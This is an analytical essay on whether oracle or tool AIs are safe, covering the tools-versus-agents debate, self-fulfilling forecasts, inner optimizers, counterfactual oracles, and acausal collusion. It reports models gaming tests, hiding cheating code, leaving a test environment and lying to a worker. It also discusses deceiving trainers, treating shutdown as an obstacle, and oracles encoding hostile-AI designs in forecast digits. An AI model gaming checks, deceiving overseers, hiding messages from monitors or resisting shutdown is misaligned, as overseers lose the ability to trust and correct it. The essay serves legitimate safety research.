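In the first line, a fixed procedure writes the description after the search has finished. That procedure doesn't factor in the chance of adoption, so it doesn't favor the phrase "adaptive traffic management". In the second line, the program searches over messages and selects a misleading one whenever it leads to more success than an honest one. Commenters under *Tools versus agents* drew the same distinction. One wrote that a tool only has to report correctly which plans score highest on the parameter and isn't trying to produce output that maximizes it. Another replied that this holds only if the parameter doesn't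 account for how the operators will respond to the plan.

Karnofsky had used AIXI as his example. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It predicts its future inputs by combining a vast number of possible programs, and Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows what any of those programs represents. The plans it produces are bare motor commands, and no fixed printing routine could turn them into something a person could read. Karnofsky replied that software developers had solved this kind of problem many times. Google Maps doesn't work out a route the way a driver would, and a driver couldn't make sense of its raw calculations, but he can still understand the route from its map. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and nobody could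 easily explain any of its recommendations. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good interfaces for understanding it.

Today's language models partly support both sides. They can explain a plan in fluent English, which AIXI could not. But the same trained network produces both the plan and the explanation, and if developers have rewarded that network for answers people like, a fixed algorithm no longer produces the presentation. Karnofsky's separation is sound as a design principle, but few developers build systems that way.

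Even where the separation holds, it removes only the incentive to deceive. The first line of the formula still selects the handover plan, at 90%, and the fixed description may still omit something important. Karnofsky's reply therefore answers Yudkowsky's point about manipulation better than his point about unlisted consequences.

### Long tasks and "wanting"

By 2023, language models could do a great deal but didn't seem to want anything, and some people asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), responded in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He observed that AI was also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and claimed that this was more or less the same fact as its apparent lack of wants.

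Soares used "wanting" to mean only a pattern of behaviour. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long tasks in a large, surprising world keep running into obstacles, so a system that finishes them must keep returning to its target. Soares considered this almost a tautology. He also claimed, with what he admitted was less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for or asked for. If it differs, an attempt to shut the system down is another obstacle to reaching it.

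If the argument holds, people can't just ask an oracle for a complete plan and carry it out by hand. In a comment made elsewhere that participants brought into the discussion, Soares argued that no oracle could list all its chess moves before a game, because the right moves depend on the opponent's. A research project with 20 experiments and three possible results for each has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, paths. An oracle asked for the whole plan can fail, run out of time, or recommend running a reasoner that responds to results as they arrive. Otherwise people must report each result to the oracle and ask what to do next, and he thought that calling such a system an "oracle" was falsely reassuring.

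Several participants saw nothing wrong with asking what to do next. A system may be very good at answering "Which action would lead to the most X?", but it wants X in a worrying sense only if it keeps pursuing X when somebody asks about Y. If its target changes with the question, its users can control it, and the classic arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do so. On this view, Soares had moved from a harmless sense of wanting, in which a system suggests ways round an obstacle when asked, to a dangerous one, in which it resists its users. A chess program illustrates the difference. It plans many moves ahead and recovers from setbacks on the board, but it does nothing if its opponent tips the board over.

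Defenders of Soares replied that the model and its scaffold should be judged together. A language model may have no lasting goal, but a scaffold that repeatedly prompts it for ways to reach X does pursue X and works around obstacles. That is true, but it supports the defenders of tools as much as their critics, because people can read the scaffold's code and delete the loop. The remaining question is whether training a model to do well in such loops gives it goals that persist after the loop is gone.

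*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) bears on the first part of Soares's claim. It tested whether simple measures of persistence, dexterity and adaptability predict how well AI agents do on more complex work. Scores on one test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. These preliminary results fit the idea that long tasks require a system to adjust and carry on. But stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so high correlations are not very surprising. They also don't show what a system would do if its user changed the goal halfway through.

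A later review under Soares's post lists three ways to avoid his conclusion. An AI could want to finish a long task but want more strongly to act with integrity. Its wants could take an internal form that never leads it to turn against its developers. Or people could decline to build systems that complete long tasks on their own, for example by using oracles and keeping people involved throughout. The third is the oracle proposal, which Soares's argument doesn't refute. If he is right, a safe oracle will be poor at long tasks unless people supply the persistence, which counts against its usefulness more than its safety.

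### The case that AIs are already not tools

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in 2025 in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This time they could cite real systems instead of imagined planners. They argued that developers can't simply decide that a modern AI will be a docile tool, because its behavior comes out of training. Models told to say "I don't know" still made up answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly or by altering the tests, and users reported that it put the cheating code where they were less likely to notice it. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4, which needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Yudkowsky and Soares expected such initiative to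 increase as companies trained models on harder and longer tasks to meet demand for agents from customers and investors.

This evidence is strong against the view that calling a product a tool makes it one. It also fits Soares's prediction, since models have become better at long tasks and have shown more unwanted initiative over the same period. Skill at long tasks and initiative might still be separable, because developers have pursued both by rewarding models for results. A model rewarded for passing tests will learn to cheat on them if cheating works, whether or not long tasks require a model to want things. The invented answers are a different kind of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say these come from imitating the confident answers in the training text, so they are errors of accuracy, not evidence of a plan. None of the examples involves a predictor trained only on fixed records,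 as Bengio proposes.

### Which questions the objection reaches

Defenders of oracles also reply, more generally, that an oracle selects its answer for truth, while an agent selects its output for its effect. This difference should be visible in behaviour. Suppose the council announces that it will do the opposite of whatever the system recommends. A system that selects its output for the effect on road deaths would recommend the worst plan, so that the council would carry out the best one. An oracle asked about the junction plan would still answer 60%, because the council's announcement doesn't change what would happen if the city rebuilt the junctions.

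Selecting answers for truth is a weaker safeguard when the user asks which plan is most likely to succeed, because the true answer identifies what would have the greatest effect. In the city's case, that answer is the handover plan, and a perfectly honest oracle would give it. The same problem arises when a user asks for the best program to run in a robot and means to install the code without reading it.

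The objection is therefore strongest against open-ended requests for plans, especially when the goal is large, the deadline is distant and the people who will carry out the plan can't follow the reasoning. It is weaker against requests for simple designs, because engineers can test a pump or a short program before they depend on it, and a pump's performance doesn't depend on persuading anyone. It is stronger against a request for a whole fusion power station design with advice on suppliers and project management, because such a design is also a plan for influencing what people do.

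The objection mostly doesn't apply to forecasts about plans that people wrote or to questions about facts. One part still applies, which is Yudkowsky's point about the Rubik's Cube. If a question is so hard that answering it takes original research, the system has to search for ways of finding the answer, even if the answer is a single number. A system that chooses its own experiments and writes its own programs to do this is planning, even if its user didn't ask for a plan.

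## The objection that a predictor can change what it predicts

People act on forecasts, so a forecast can help cause the event it describes. Suppose a grocer orders exactly as many loaves as a program forecasts the shop will sell, and customers want 200. If the program forecasts 50, the shop sells 50 and the forecast is perfect, but any other forecast up to 200 would have been perfect too. A reader of Nuño Sempere's *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (2020) described a similar shop and remarked that its forecast would be 100% accurate and still very bad.

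Each of these figures is a fixed point, a prediction that remains accurate after people have heard it and responded. Other forecasts make what they predict less likely, and LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls these self-refuting. The objection to oracles is that training for accuracy might favour forecasts because of their effects, even in a system that has no designed goal and can only answer questions.

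### The Predict-O-Matic

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski published a well-known version of the objection as a short story on LessWrong on 15 October 2019. It concerns the Predict-O-Matic, a forecasting machine trained only to be accurate. An intern, an engineer, a mathematician and an economist give confident but conflicting accounts of what it will do.

In a follow-up two days later, Demski wrote that he couldn't confidently stand behind any character's view, and that writing a story had let him set out the arguments without all their caveats. He meant the ending partly to suggest that nobody had got it right. He wanted to understand how such a machine would behave more than to argue that it was safe or dangerous. The story contains four separate failures, and a training method that prevents one of them can leave the others in place.

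### Several answers that would all come true

The intern argues that several forecasts may each come true if announced, as with the loaves, and that the machine will have to choose between them. Demski says in a follow-up that most learning algorithms don't choose. An exception is logical induction, a mathematical method for assigning probabilities to statements, which searches exhaustively for fixed points, meaning forecasts that come true once announced. The search takes a lot of computation, but it would let designers pick the fixed point they prefer. Ordinary training may never reach a fixed point.

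Suppose, for example, that a program forecasts how long it takes to cross a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is long, so that the crossing takes 80 minutes minus the forecast. If the program announces 30 minutes, more drivers come and the crossing takes 50. If it then repeats the last time it observed, it announces 50, drivers stay away, and the crossing takes 30. The forecasts alternate between 30 and 50 indefinitely. If the program instead moves its forecast only halfway toward the last observed time, it next announces 40, and the crossing takes 40. The result depends on the size of the correction, which an engineer may have set without thinking about drivers.

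A machine can get stuck on a bad self-fulfilling answer only if people act on its forecasts. Its forecasting method must also search for fixed points, or its developers must train it on what happened after its announcements. The grocer's program is trained in this second way. Its next batch of records will show 50 loaves sold every day, and training on them will confirm the forecast of 50. According to a correction to *Predictors as Agents*, a model in such a loop will probably settle on fixed points that suit its learning bias, which favors simpler ones, without searching for the best. That makes the machine seem less like a schemer, but a simple fixed point can still be a bad one, like the forecast that leaves 150 of the grocer's customers without bread.

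An older paper on election polls, which Sempere quotes, shows that even if voters react to a published poll, a pollster can always publish at least one figure that will come true without changing who wins. But there may also be a figure that would come true and change the winner. A pollster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the first figure to the second.

### A more predictable world

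The story also describes the image in George Orwell's *1984* of a boot stamping on a human face for ever as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". If many different forecasts would come true if made, the ones that make the world more predictable might score better. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that even when every possible forecast would come true, some score higher than others. This can shape the machine only if its training rewards a forecast for the low error it brought about.

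Reinforcement learning can give a program credit for the effect its forecast has on the outcome. Demski thinks supervised learning is critically different, because each update moves the program towards the answer it should have given. If it forecast a 30-minute crossing and the crossing took 50, the update moves it towards 50, whatever caused the delay, rather than towards the announcement that would have produced the calmest traffic. A program could find that announcement if it learned only that its error was 20 minutes and tried other announcements until the error shrank.

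Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) applies this reasoning to forecasts made one after another. Suppose the program could make Tuesday easy to forecast by exaggerating Monday's delays so badly that drivers gave up on the bridge. The exaggeration raises Monday's loss, so the update weakens the parts of the network that produced it. Tuesday's low loss strengthens the parts that produced Tuesday's forecast, and many parts could have done so without contributing to the exaggeration. The parts that manipulate drivers therefore tend to lose out to parts that benefit without manipulating. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, tracks how Monday's behaviour helped on Tuesday, so it can reward the manipulation. Demski calls these ideas "very rough intuitions" and asks whether anyone can make them formal. He also allows that the parts that manipulate and the parts that benefit might happen to coincide,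 though he thinks such an arrangement would be fragile.

Wei Dai stated a stricter condition. Self-confirming predictions can't arise in training if, during a training episode, the output goes only to a secure program that compares it with the recorded answer. Scientist AI's rule that developers must choose between versions of the predictor using only fixed data has a similar purpose.

A machine that keeps learning from the public's response does not meet Wei Dai's condition. In a comment under John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), a reply to the story, Vanessa Kosoy gave a small model of what can happen. In each round the machine announces either A or B. If it announces A, A follows 99% of the time and B 1%. If it announces B, B always follows. The machine assumes that its announcements have no effect. It estimates how often B occurs from past rounds and announces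 B with that probability. When it announces B half the time, B occurs 50.5% of the time, so the estimate rises slowly. Eventually the machine always announces B, the more reliable outcome, even though its training only ever gave it the right answers.

The change can be extremely slow. If the machine averages over all past rounds, the number of rounds must grow about 2¹⁰⁰-fold before the share of A announcements falls from a half to a quarter. If developers retrain it only on each new large batch of rounds, the same drop takes about 69 batches. If A followed its own announcement only 80% of the time, the share would fall almost to a quarter after three batches. Whether this failure matters in practice therefore depends on how strongly people respond to forecasts and how heavily developers train on recent responses.

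In the same discussion, Demski gave the example of a person who keeps asking the machine what he is going to do, and often does what it predicts. The machine learns which predictions work best as suggestions, and his behaviour becomes more and more regular. Demski pointed out that the two together have the effect of a search for fixed points, even though neither is searching for them.

### Surprises that only one part foresees

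The economist in the story has the opposite worry. In a prediction market, where people bet on events, a trader who can cause an unlikely event can bet on it cheaply and then make it happen. The story's examples include assassinating someone and flooding the streets with jelly beans. A learning system could contain something like these traders if it consists of many competing hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict better.

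Demski worked through such a case in a later post. The hypotheses can write to a diagnostic log that engineers read, so they have a way to influence events. Suppose a hypothesis with 1% of the weight writes a message that will lead the engineers to make an unusual decision. It gives that decision a probability of 90%, while all the others give it 1%. When the engineers make the decision, Bayes' rule raises the hypothesis's weight from 1% to

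0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%

If the message had made the engineers so predictable that every hypothesis gave their decision a 90% probability, the weight would have stayed at 1%. Competition between hypotheses therefore favours events that are hard for the rest of the system to predict, the opposite of the pressure towards a regular world.

This failure can occur only if hypotheses gain by outperforming one another, they have a way to affect what happens, and at least one is sophisticated enough to exploit it. One commenter objected that a hypothesis in probability theory is only an event and can't do anything. Demski replied that in a working program each hypothesis might be a piece of code that does many things.

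The failure is harder to derive for today's neural networks, because training adjusts a single network instead of reweighting many hypotheses. Demski suggested that parts of a large network might compete in a similar way, but he called the analogy imperfect. The story's engineer goes further and claims that the machine might maximize its own prediction error. This is the most speculative of the story's failures. Demski called it a speculative conjecture that came to him while writing, and after trying to develop it, he wrote that he didn't particularly trust any of his reasoning.

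### An inner optimizer

At the end of the story, the machine turns out to contain "a large cluster of connections which thinks strategically". This cluster distorts some of its predictions for purposes other than accuracy. The learning algorithm keeps it because its useful predictions outweigh the distortions.

This kind of inner optimizer could arise even if developers trained only on old records, with no feedback from forecasts to training data. Evan Hubinger, whose work on inner optimizers the story draws on, told Demski that the characters all discuss where training leads in the long run but ignore its inductive bias, the kinds of model it tends to favour. That bias alone might produce an inner optimizer, and Demski agreed. *Partial Agency* also says that the free-rider argument doesn't rule one out, because a single coherent structure can collect all the credit and few rivals can exploit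 its strategy without understanding it.

Kosoy added that an agent inside the predictor could answer correctly until it had the chance to give one answer with irreversible consequences. Training would penalize that answer if it proved false, but the penalty might come too late. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* argued that once a model can deceive its trainers, it could have almost any goal, because deception helps it do well in training whatever the goal is.

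Commenters on *Partial Agency* disagreed about which goals a predictor is likely to learn. Wei Dai described a model whose goal is to minimize the number in the computer's memory that records its loss. It would answer well until it could take over the computer and overwrite the number. Another commenter thought this possible but very surprising, since such a goal requires a complicated picture of the computer, and training should find simpler goals first. Neither view gives much reason to think that a predictor with a goal of any kind would be safe.

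### Does the machine have to recognize itself?

Much of the story seems to assume that the machine takes its own influence into account. Maxwell doubted that it would, and offered $100 for a clear account of what could go wrong if it didn't. He compared learning algorithms to Cartesian dualists, who hold that the mind is separate from the physical world. The machine's model of the world may include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, which makes forecasts that people follow. But the model doesn't identify this object as the machine itself, so the machine treats it like any other object.

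Maxwell also argued that the machine has no access to its answer before computing it. He imagined a stock analyst who thinks Acme Corp is overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realizes that his column would make investors sell, so he looks for one that would still be true after people read it. Maxwell argued that this check is an extra step, and that a program that takes in data and returns a prediction doesn't perform it unless someone builds it in or training produces it.

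Hubinger answered that training is biased towards simple models. A predictor with a detailed model of itself would hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of the Predict-O-Matic. A simpler model would use the same machinery for both, and Hubinger thought this would amount to the sense of self that Maxwell expected it to lack.

Maxwell replied that a compression program isn't especially good at compressing its own source code, and that a network trained for one task would do badly if asked to predict some of its own parameters. Hubinger objected that the model needs to represent how it arrives at predictions, which is different from knowing its parameters, and that in a network like GPT-2 nearly all of that process is learned. Maxwell then pointed out that someone can assume all staplers work alike without believing they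 are all the same stapler.

The stapler example shows a gap in Hubinger's argument, because a model can reuse machinery to simulate a similar system without identifying itself with that system. But the gap may not matter much for safety, since a predictor that simulates the Predict-O-Matic's next announcement and then works out how people will respond has taken its own influence into account, even if it doesn't know that the influence is its own.

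Lukas Finnveden's objection concerned a machine that makes real forecasts and is trained on a loss computed from what happens afterwards. A version that can reason about its own effects and find fixed points would make more forecasts that come true, so training would favour it over a dualist version. Maxwell replied that the training algorithm fits recorded pairs of situations and outcomes and doesn't account for how the world will react. The two had different kinds of training in mind. Finnveden agreed that a machine trained on fixed data and then frozen would probably stay dualist, and Maxwell thought Finnveden's setup sounded more like reinforcement learning.

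Finnveden identified a remaining practical danger. People might train a machine on the outcomes of its live forecasts and believe that they were doing ordinary supervised learning, even though the machine could change the data that determined its score. He was most confident that this would push the machine towards fixed points if the training algorithm tried random changes until something worked. The usual method calculates each update as if the machine's forecasts did not affect the data, so the pressure towards fixed points is less direct. His argument applies more clearly when developers deploy several versions and keep the one with the best record.

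### Self-fulfilling answers without self-awareness

Maxwell soon weakened his own case in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), which described ways a machine with no model of itself could still arrive at a fixed point. In the simplest, the operators ask the same question repeatedly, and each time the data include the previous answer and how people are likely to react to it. If the bridge crossing took 60 minutes minus half the announced figure, successive announcements could run 30, 45, 37.5, 41.25 and so on, approaching 40, the figure that would come true if announced.

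A predictor could also change what it predicts merely because it believes that some forecaster is reliable. Suppose the machine drafts a story of the future and revises it until the parts fit together, and it has learned that a certain forecaster's predictions always come true. Any draft in which that forecaster is wrong looks implausible, so the machine changes either the forecast or the events until they match. The forecaster could be the machine itself or another one on the same table. When a reader pressed him for details, Maxwell conceded that this wasn't certain to happen, because fixing one part of the story might spoil another. He still thought that a good search would tend to end at a fixed point, where the forecast and the events match.

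In his last case, a machine simulates itself, and that simulation may simulate itself in turn, until a simulation deep in the stack runs out of computing power and crashes. The simulation above it predicts what happens after the crash, the next one up predicts what happens after that prediction, and each layer may come a step closer to a fixed point.

Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut. In Bunthut's example, the machine believes that a metal box on the user's desk makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely his digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how hard he works to protect them, which depends on what the box tells him. People with insecure files buy more paper and paperclips, so the machine concludes that the box would give the lowest probability that would be correct once announced. The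 box is the machine itself, and an honest predictor gives that probability because announcing it makes it correct.

The example starts from a strange false belief, and Bunthut doesn't explain how a machine would acquire it. But the belief becomes true once the machine acts on it, so pursuing accuracy alone would never correct it. Maxwell suggested asking the machine to forecast what would happen if everyone ignored its forecast. This idea is related to the counterfactual oracle, which developers score only when nobody reads its answer.

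### Forecasts that changed events

Sempere collected real cases in which forecasting interfered with the world, and called some of them speculative. One was a forecast from the summer of 2014 that Ebola might reach 1.4 million cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The real number was far lower, and a later assessment described the forecast as a "call to arms" that helped to trigger the international response. Sempere classifies this as a fixed point, but the forecast was closer to self-refuting, and people were better off because it didn't come true. The case shows that a published number can have enormous effects, but it isn't an example of a forecaster settling on a bad self-fulfilling answer or of a learning system gaining accuracy by changing events.

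Something closer to the economist's worry happened on the betting site PredictIt. In July 2017 an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica, whose website was only weeks old, released a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan by 30% to 26%. Shares that would pay $1 if Stabenow won re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. Anyone who knew that the poll was bogus could have bought at 63 and sold at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected that PredictIt users had made up the poll, mainly to fool the press and perhaps also to move the market. A statement on behalf of Delphi denied that moving the market was a motive.

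The incentive here resembles that of the hypothesis that writes to the log, because a trader can profit by causing something that others don't expect. But the poll mainly moved the betting price. Its effect on the race is less clear, though Kid Rock shared the result and soon said he would take a "hard look" at running. The people involved also understood what they were doing, so the episode isn't evidence that training would produce such behaviour in a model.

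Sempere uses surnames as an example of the push towards a predictable world. In many cultures, people changed names over their lives or used different names with different groups, which made it hard for officials to estimate how much they could tax or how many men they could conscript. States therefore imposed permanent family names, often against local resistance. The example shows that people do reshape the world to make it easier to predict, but these officials could give orders and wanted more than accurate figures. A predictor that can only answer questions would have to influence the people who read its forecasts to get a similar result. Sempere also lists unwanted agency among the parable's problems, but gives no real example of an inner optimizer.

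## The objection that an oracle can pass on messages from a future hostile AI

A forecast that nobody reads can't change what people do. Armstrong used this fact to design an oracle with nothing to gain by influencing its readers. But in 2019 a commenter noticed that such an oracle might still have a reason to pass on a message from a future hostile AI. This objection requires more assumptions than the others, and parts of it are very speculative, though a version about language models requires far fewer assumptions.

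### Two designs for a safer oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assumed a worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle maximizes a reward and can affect the world only through its answers. At least one possible answer would trick or persuade people into releasing it, and release would bring the highest reward. Under ordinary scoring, the oracle would give that answer.

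Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, say 1%, a random erasure event occurs. A computer then hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. In the other 99% of cases the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. In symbols,

reward = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the value it had to predict, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², under which honest reporting earns the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. An answer that persuades its readers to release the oracle scores zero, because any answer that is read scores zero. The oracle's best answer is therefore an honest estimate of what F would be if nobody read the forecast.

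Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6, while a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from cases where its forecast was erased, so it learned to answer 6. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not when the forecast was published, because it was predicting what the profit would have been without the forecast.

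The design restricts what people can ask. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. The operators also must not respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, because the original oracle could anticipate this and would then predict a world in which people had read the other oracle's answer.

The low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no", or the names of twenty companies whose shares might do best next week. People read its answer before the outcome is known, so it can still make a self-fulfilling prediction. But its answer can't contain a persuasive argument or a computer program. Its reward for each answer must also not depend on later questions, because a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful message.

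Several oracles could cause the same problem. Suppose that any message of up to five bits is safe, and a question has 1,024 possible answers. The operators might ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and another for the last five. If they can't check either half separately, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message and share the benefit.

Armstrong had described both oracles as maximizing a reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), he concluded that the counterfactual oracle doesn't need to maximize a reward and could be a plain sequence predictor. An erasure then marks a case that developers may use for training. This makes the design easier to combine with ordinary supervised learning, and it weakens any objection that relies on an oracle seeking reward.

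### The bucket chain

A LessWrong user called cousin_it proposed using the counterfactual oracle to get messages from the future. People would commit to waiting a week after any erasure and then writing the most useful message they could to their past selves, perhaps including new scientific papers or the locations of disasters. They would ask the oracle to predict that message. In the 99% of cases without an erasure, they would read the prediction and so have the message a week early. A series of oracles could relay messages from further ahead. But cousin_it warned that a hostile AI that arose during the wait could write the message itself.

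Armstrong showed that the danger doesn't depend on asking for a message. Suppose that on Monday people ask an oracle for Wednesday's wheat price, and that a laboratory will release a hostile AI on Tuesday if all oracles answer honestly. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If an erasure hides Monday's forecast, the hostile AI still appears on Tuesday. It takes control of the wheat market and can make Wednesday's price match the forecast exactly.
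2. It does this only if the forecast contains instructions, perhaps hidden in the last few digits, that would have led readers to build a hostile AI on Monday.
3. The oracle predicts this policy and finds that a forecast with the instructions will score higher than an honest one.
4. The oracle must answer before the random draw. In 99% of cases people read the forecast, follow the instructions and get a hostile AI a day early.

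On Monday, the oracle predicts what an AI would do on Tuesday after an erasure, which usually doesn't happen. This doesn't require anything to travel back in time.

Suppose another oracle runs on Sunday and forecasts Tuesday's price. Even if an erasure hides its answer, people will probably read Monday's forecast and build the hostile AI that day. That AI can control Tuesday's price, so it can offer Sunday's oracle the same deal, and the hostile AI may arrive on Sunday instead. If prediction horizons keep overlapping, the chain can start with a hostile AI decades in the future.

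The chain needs all of these conditions:

- A hostile AI would appear even if every oracle answered honestly. The chain can bring it forward but can't create it.
- The AI gains control of the scored outcome, or of the scoring machine, before the prediction horizon ends.
- The forecast has room for a message that makes people build a hostile AI, or at least makes this more likely, within the same horizon. Monday's oracle gains nothing from an AI that arrives next year.
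- Each earlier oracle is still waiting for its score when the next oracle's message takes effect.
- The oracle selects its answer for its score and can predict the AI's policy well enough to meet its terms.
- The hostile AI is willing to pay a cost for the sake of a world that isn't its own.

Wei Dai pointed out the last condition. If the forecast is erased, nobody has read it, and the hostile AI already exists. Rewarding the oracle uses up resources and can't make this AI arrive any sooner. The benefit goes to a hostile AI in the world where people did read the forecast.

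Decision theorists call this kind of choice counterfactual mugging. In a typical example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks a player for $100. On heads, it pays $10,000, but only if it predicted that the player would have paid on tails. Paying after tails only loses money, yet players who are disposed to pay average $4,950 per toss. A hostile AI that considers only what its actions can still cause would refuse, and the chain would never start. The oracle itself can use ordinary causal reasoning.

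cousin_it thought that the danger ruled out oracles whose answers can carry a lot of information. Wei Dai found this too categorical, since such an oracle might still be the best option available, depending on how likely the various conditions were. That seems right, because the conditions must all hold together. Today's language models certainly have room for a long message, but their developers train them mostly on existing text and on tasks with quick scores, not on outcomes that a future AI could control. Nor is there much reason to think that a current model could work out the terms of a deal with an AI nobody has built.

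### Two oracles and no hostile AI on the way

Two oracles might create a hostile AI through acausal cooperation, even if none would otherwise appear. In acausal cooperation, systems that can't communicate cooperate because each can predict how the other reasons. Suppose one counterfactual oracle forecasts share prices and another crop yields. Each has a separate 1% chance of an erasure, and an honest forecast scores 0.7 out of 1 on average. Each oracle could instead hide in its forecast the design of a hostile AI that would give the other oracle a nearly perfect score if the other had done the same.

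The stock oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer. In 99% of those cases, people still read the crop forecast, and if they build the AI it describes, that AI can make the stock forecast come true. Cooperation therefore gives the stock oracle a score of about 0.99 in those cases, compared with 0.7 for honesty, which raises its expected reward over all cases from 0.007 to 0.0099. People read both forecasts 98% of the time. The oracles then get no reward, but people may have built a hostile AI.

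The table gives the stock oracle's expected score when an erasure hides that oracle's own answer. The scores hold if a forecast with a hidden design scores zero unless the AI rewards it, and if the AI gives an honest stock oracle nothing.

| | Crop oracle is honest | Crop oracle hides a design |
|---|---|---|
| Stock oracle is honest | 0.70 | 0.007 |
| Stock oracle hides a design | 0 | 0.99 |

Hiding a design may lower the score by much less than this. If the design fits in the last few digits, an unrewarded forecast might score 0.69 instead of 0.70. The oracle would then score higher on average by cooperating, even if people built the AI only about 3% of the time they read the design. If the question were so easy that an honest answer scored 0.995, and hiding the design again lowered the score by 0.01, people would have to build the AI about 67% of the time. The incentive is therefore greatest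 for hard questions with long answers, and rounding the answers would remove some of the space for a message.

Running only one oracle doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the oracle may not be sure it is the only one. Armstrong noted that the oracle could design an AI to search for other oracles and reward those that would have cooperated.

### Changing how an oracle reasons

One precaution is to build oracles that use causal decision theory, which compares actions only by what they cause. Armstrong wrote that two causal oracles will not trade with each other, but the table shows that this depends on what each expects the other to do. A causal stock oracle that expects the crop oracle to be honest will be honest too, because 0.70 is better than 0. If it expects the crop oracle to hide a design, it will hide one too, because 0.99 is better than 0.007.

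Armstrong used this to show how a causal reasoner can be led to take part. Suppose a less careful team has built the crop oracle to use functional decision theory, so it chooses as if it were setting the output of its reasoning everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that reasoning. The two oracles know each other's code. The crop oracle commits to hiding a design, and the stock oracle sees this commitment in the code. Ordinary causal reasoning is then enough to lead the stock oracle to take part.

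His proposed remedy, "anti-FDT", combines the two theories. The stock oracle first assumes it will give a harmless default answer and works out how everyone who can predict it would respond. It then treats those responses as fixed and chooses its own best answer. The crop oracle gains nothing by hiding a design if the stock oracle won't reciprocate, so it answers honestly. The stock oracle's best response is then to answer honestly too, so the deal fails.

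Armstrong listed several ways this could fail. The crop oracle might hide a design no matter what the stock oracle did, or a different system might have built it to behave that way. The stock oracle would then treat the threat as a fixed fact and go along with it, unless it could recognize that someone had made the commitment in order to influence it. Its assumption about its own answer is also often false, so it can misjudge how others will respond. In some games it does badly even against a copy of itself. An oracle using this theory would design a successor without the theory, so its developers would have to make sure that further optimization didn't remove it.

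The remedy also doesn't help with low-bandwidth oracles that answer in turn. They receive their scores in the world where people read their answers, so even causal reasoners can collude if each adds a fragment for the next to build on. Armstrong considers both causal decision theory and his modified version safe if the oracles answer simultaneously and in isolation.

The modified theory also requires the oracle to know which oracle it is. Armstrong suggested telling it to behave as the oracle in a particular box at a particular time. A commenter objected that a distant superintelligence could run a simulation containing the same instruction. Armstrong answered that the oracle could give such simulations a prior probability of zero. The commenter replied that developers who train a large model on general question answering can't choose its prior that way.

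The same difficulty applies to the decision theory itself. Hudson and colleagues (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, distinguish causal from acausal oracles, and also ask whether an oracle considers how one prediction affects others. Training on past text may not settle these questions. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that a model's predictions never influenced that text, so training gives the model no incentive either to consider its influence or to ignore it. They think controlling which decision theory a predictor learns would be extremely difficult, if "decision theory" is even the right concept for a predictor. Nobody therefore knows how to train a present-day model to meet the specification that Armstrong proposes as a remedy.

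### Oracles that only simulate

A commenter on Armstrong's discussion described a version in which the oracles optimize nothing. Each oracle simulates the world as it would be without that oracle and reports the result. The stock oracle's simulation contains the crop oracle, whose forecast happens to encode a hostile AI. People in the simulation build the AI, which moves share prices until they encode its program, and the stock oracle reports those prices. The crop oracle's simulation contains a stock forecast that encodes the same AI, and there the AI controls the harvest. Each forecast correctly describes a world without the oracle that made it.

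The example shows that two disastrous forecasts can support each other, but two harmless forecasts could too. It doesn't explain why the simulations would settle on the disastrous pair. There is little reason to expect that unless a search favours such pairs or a hostile AI is already on the way.

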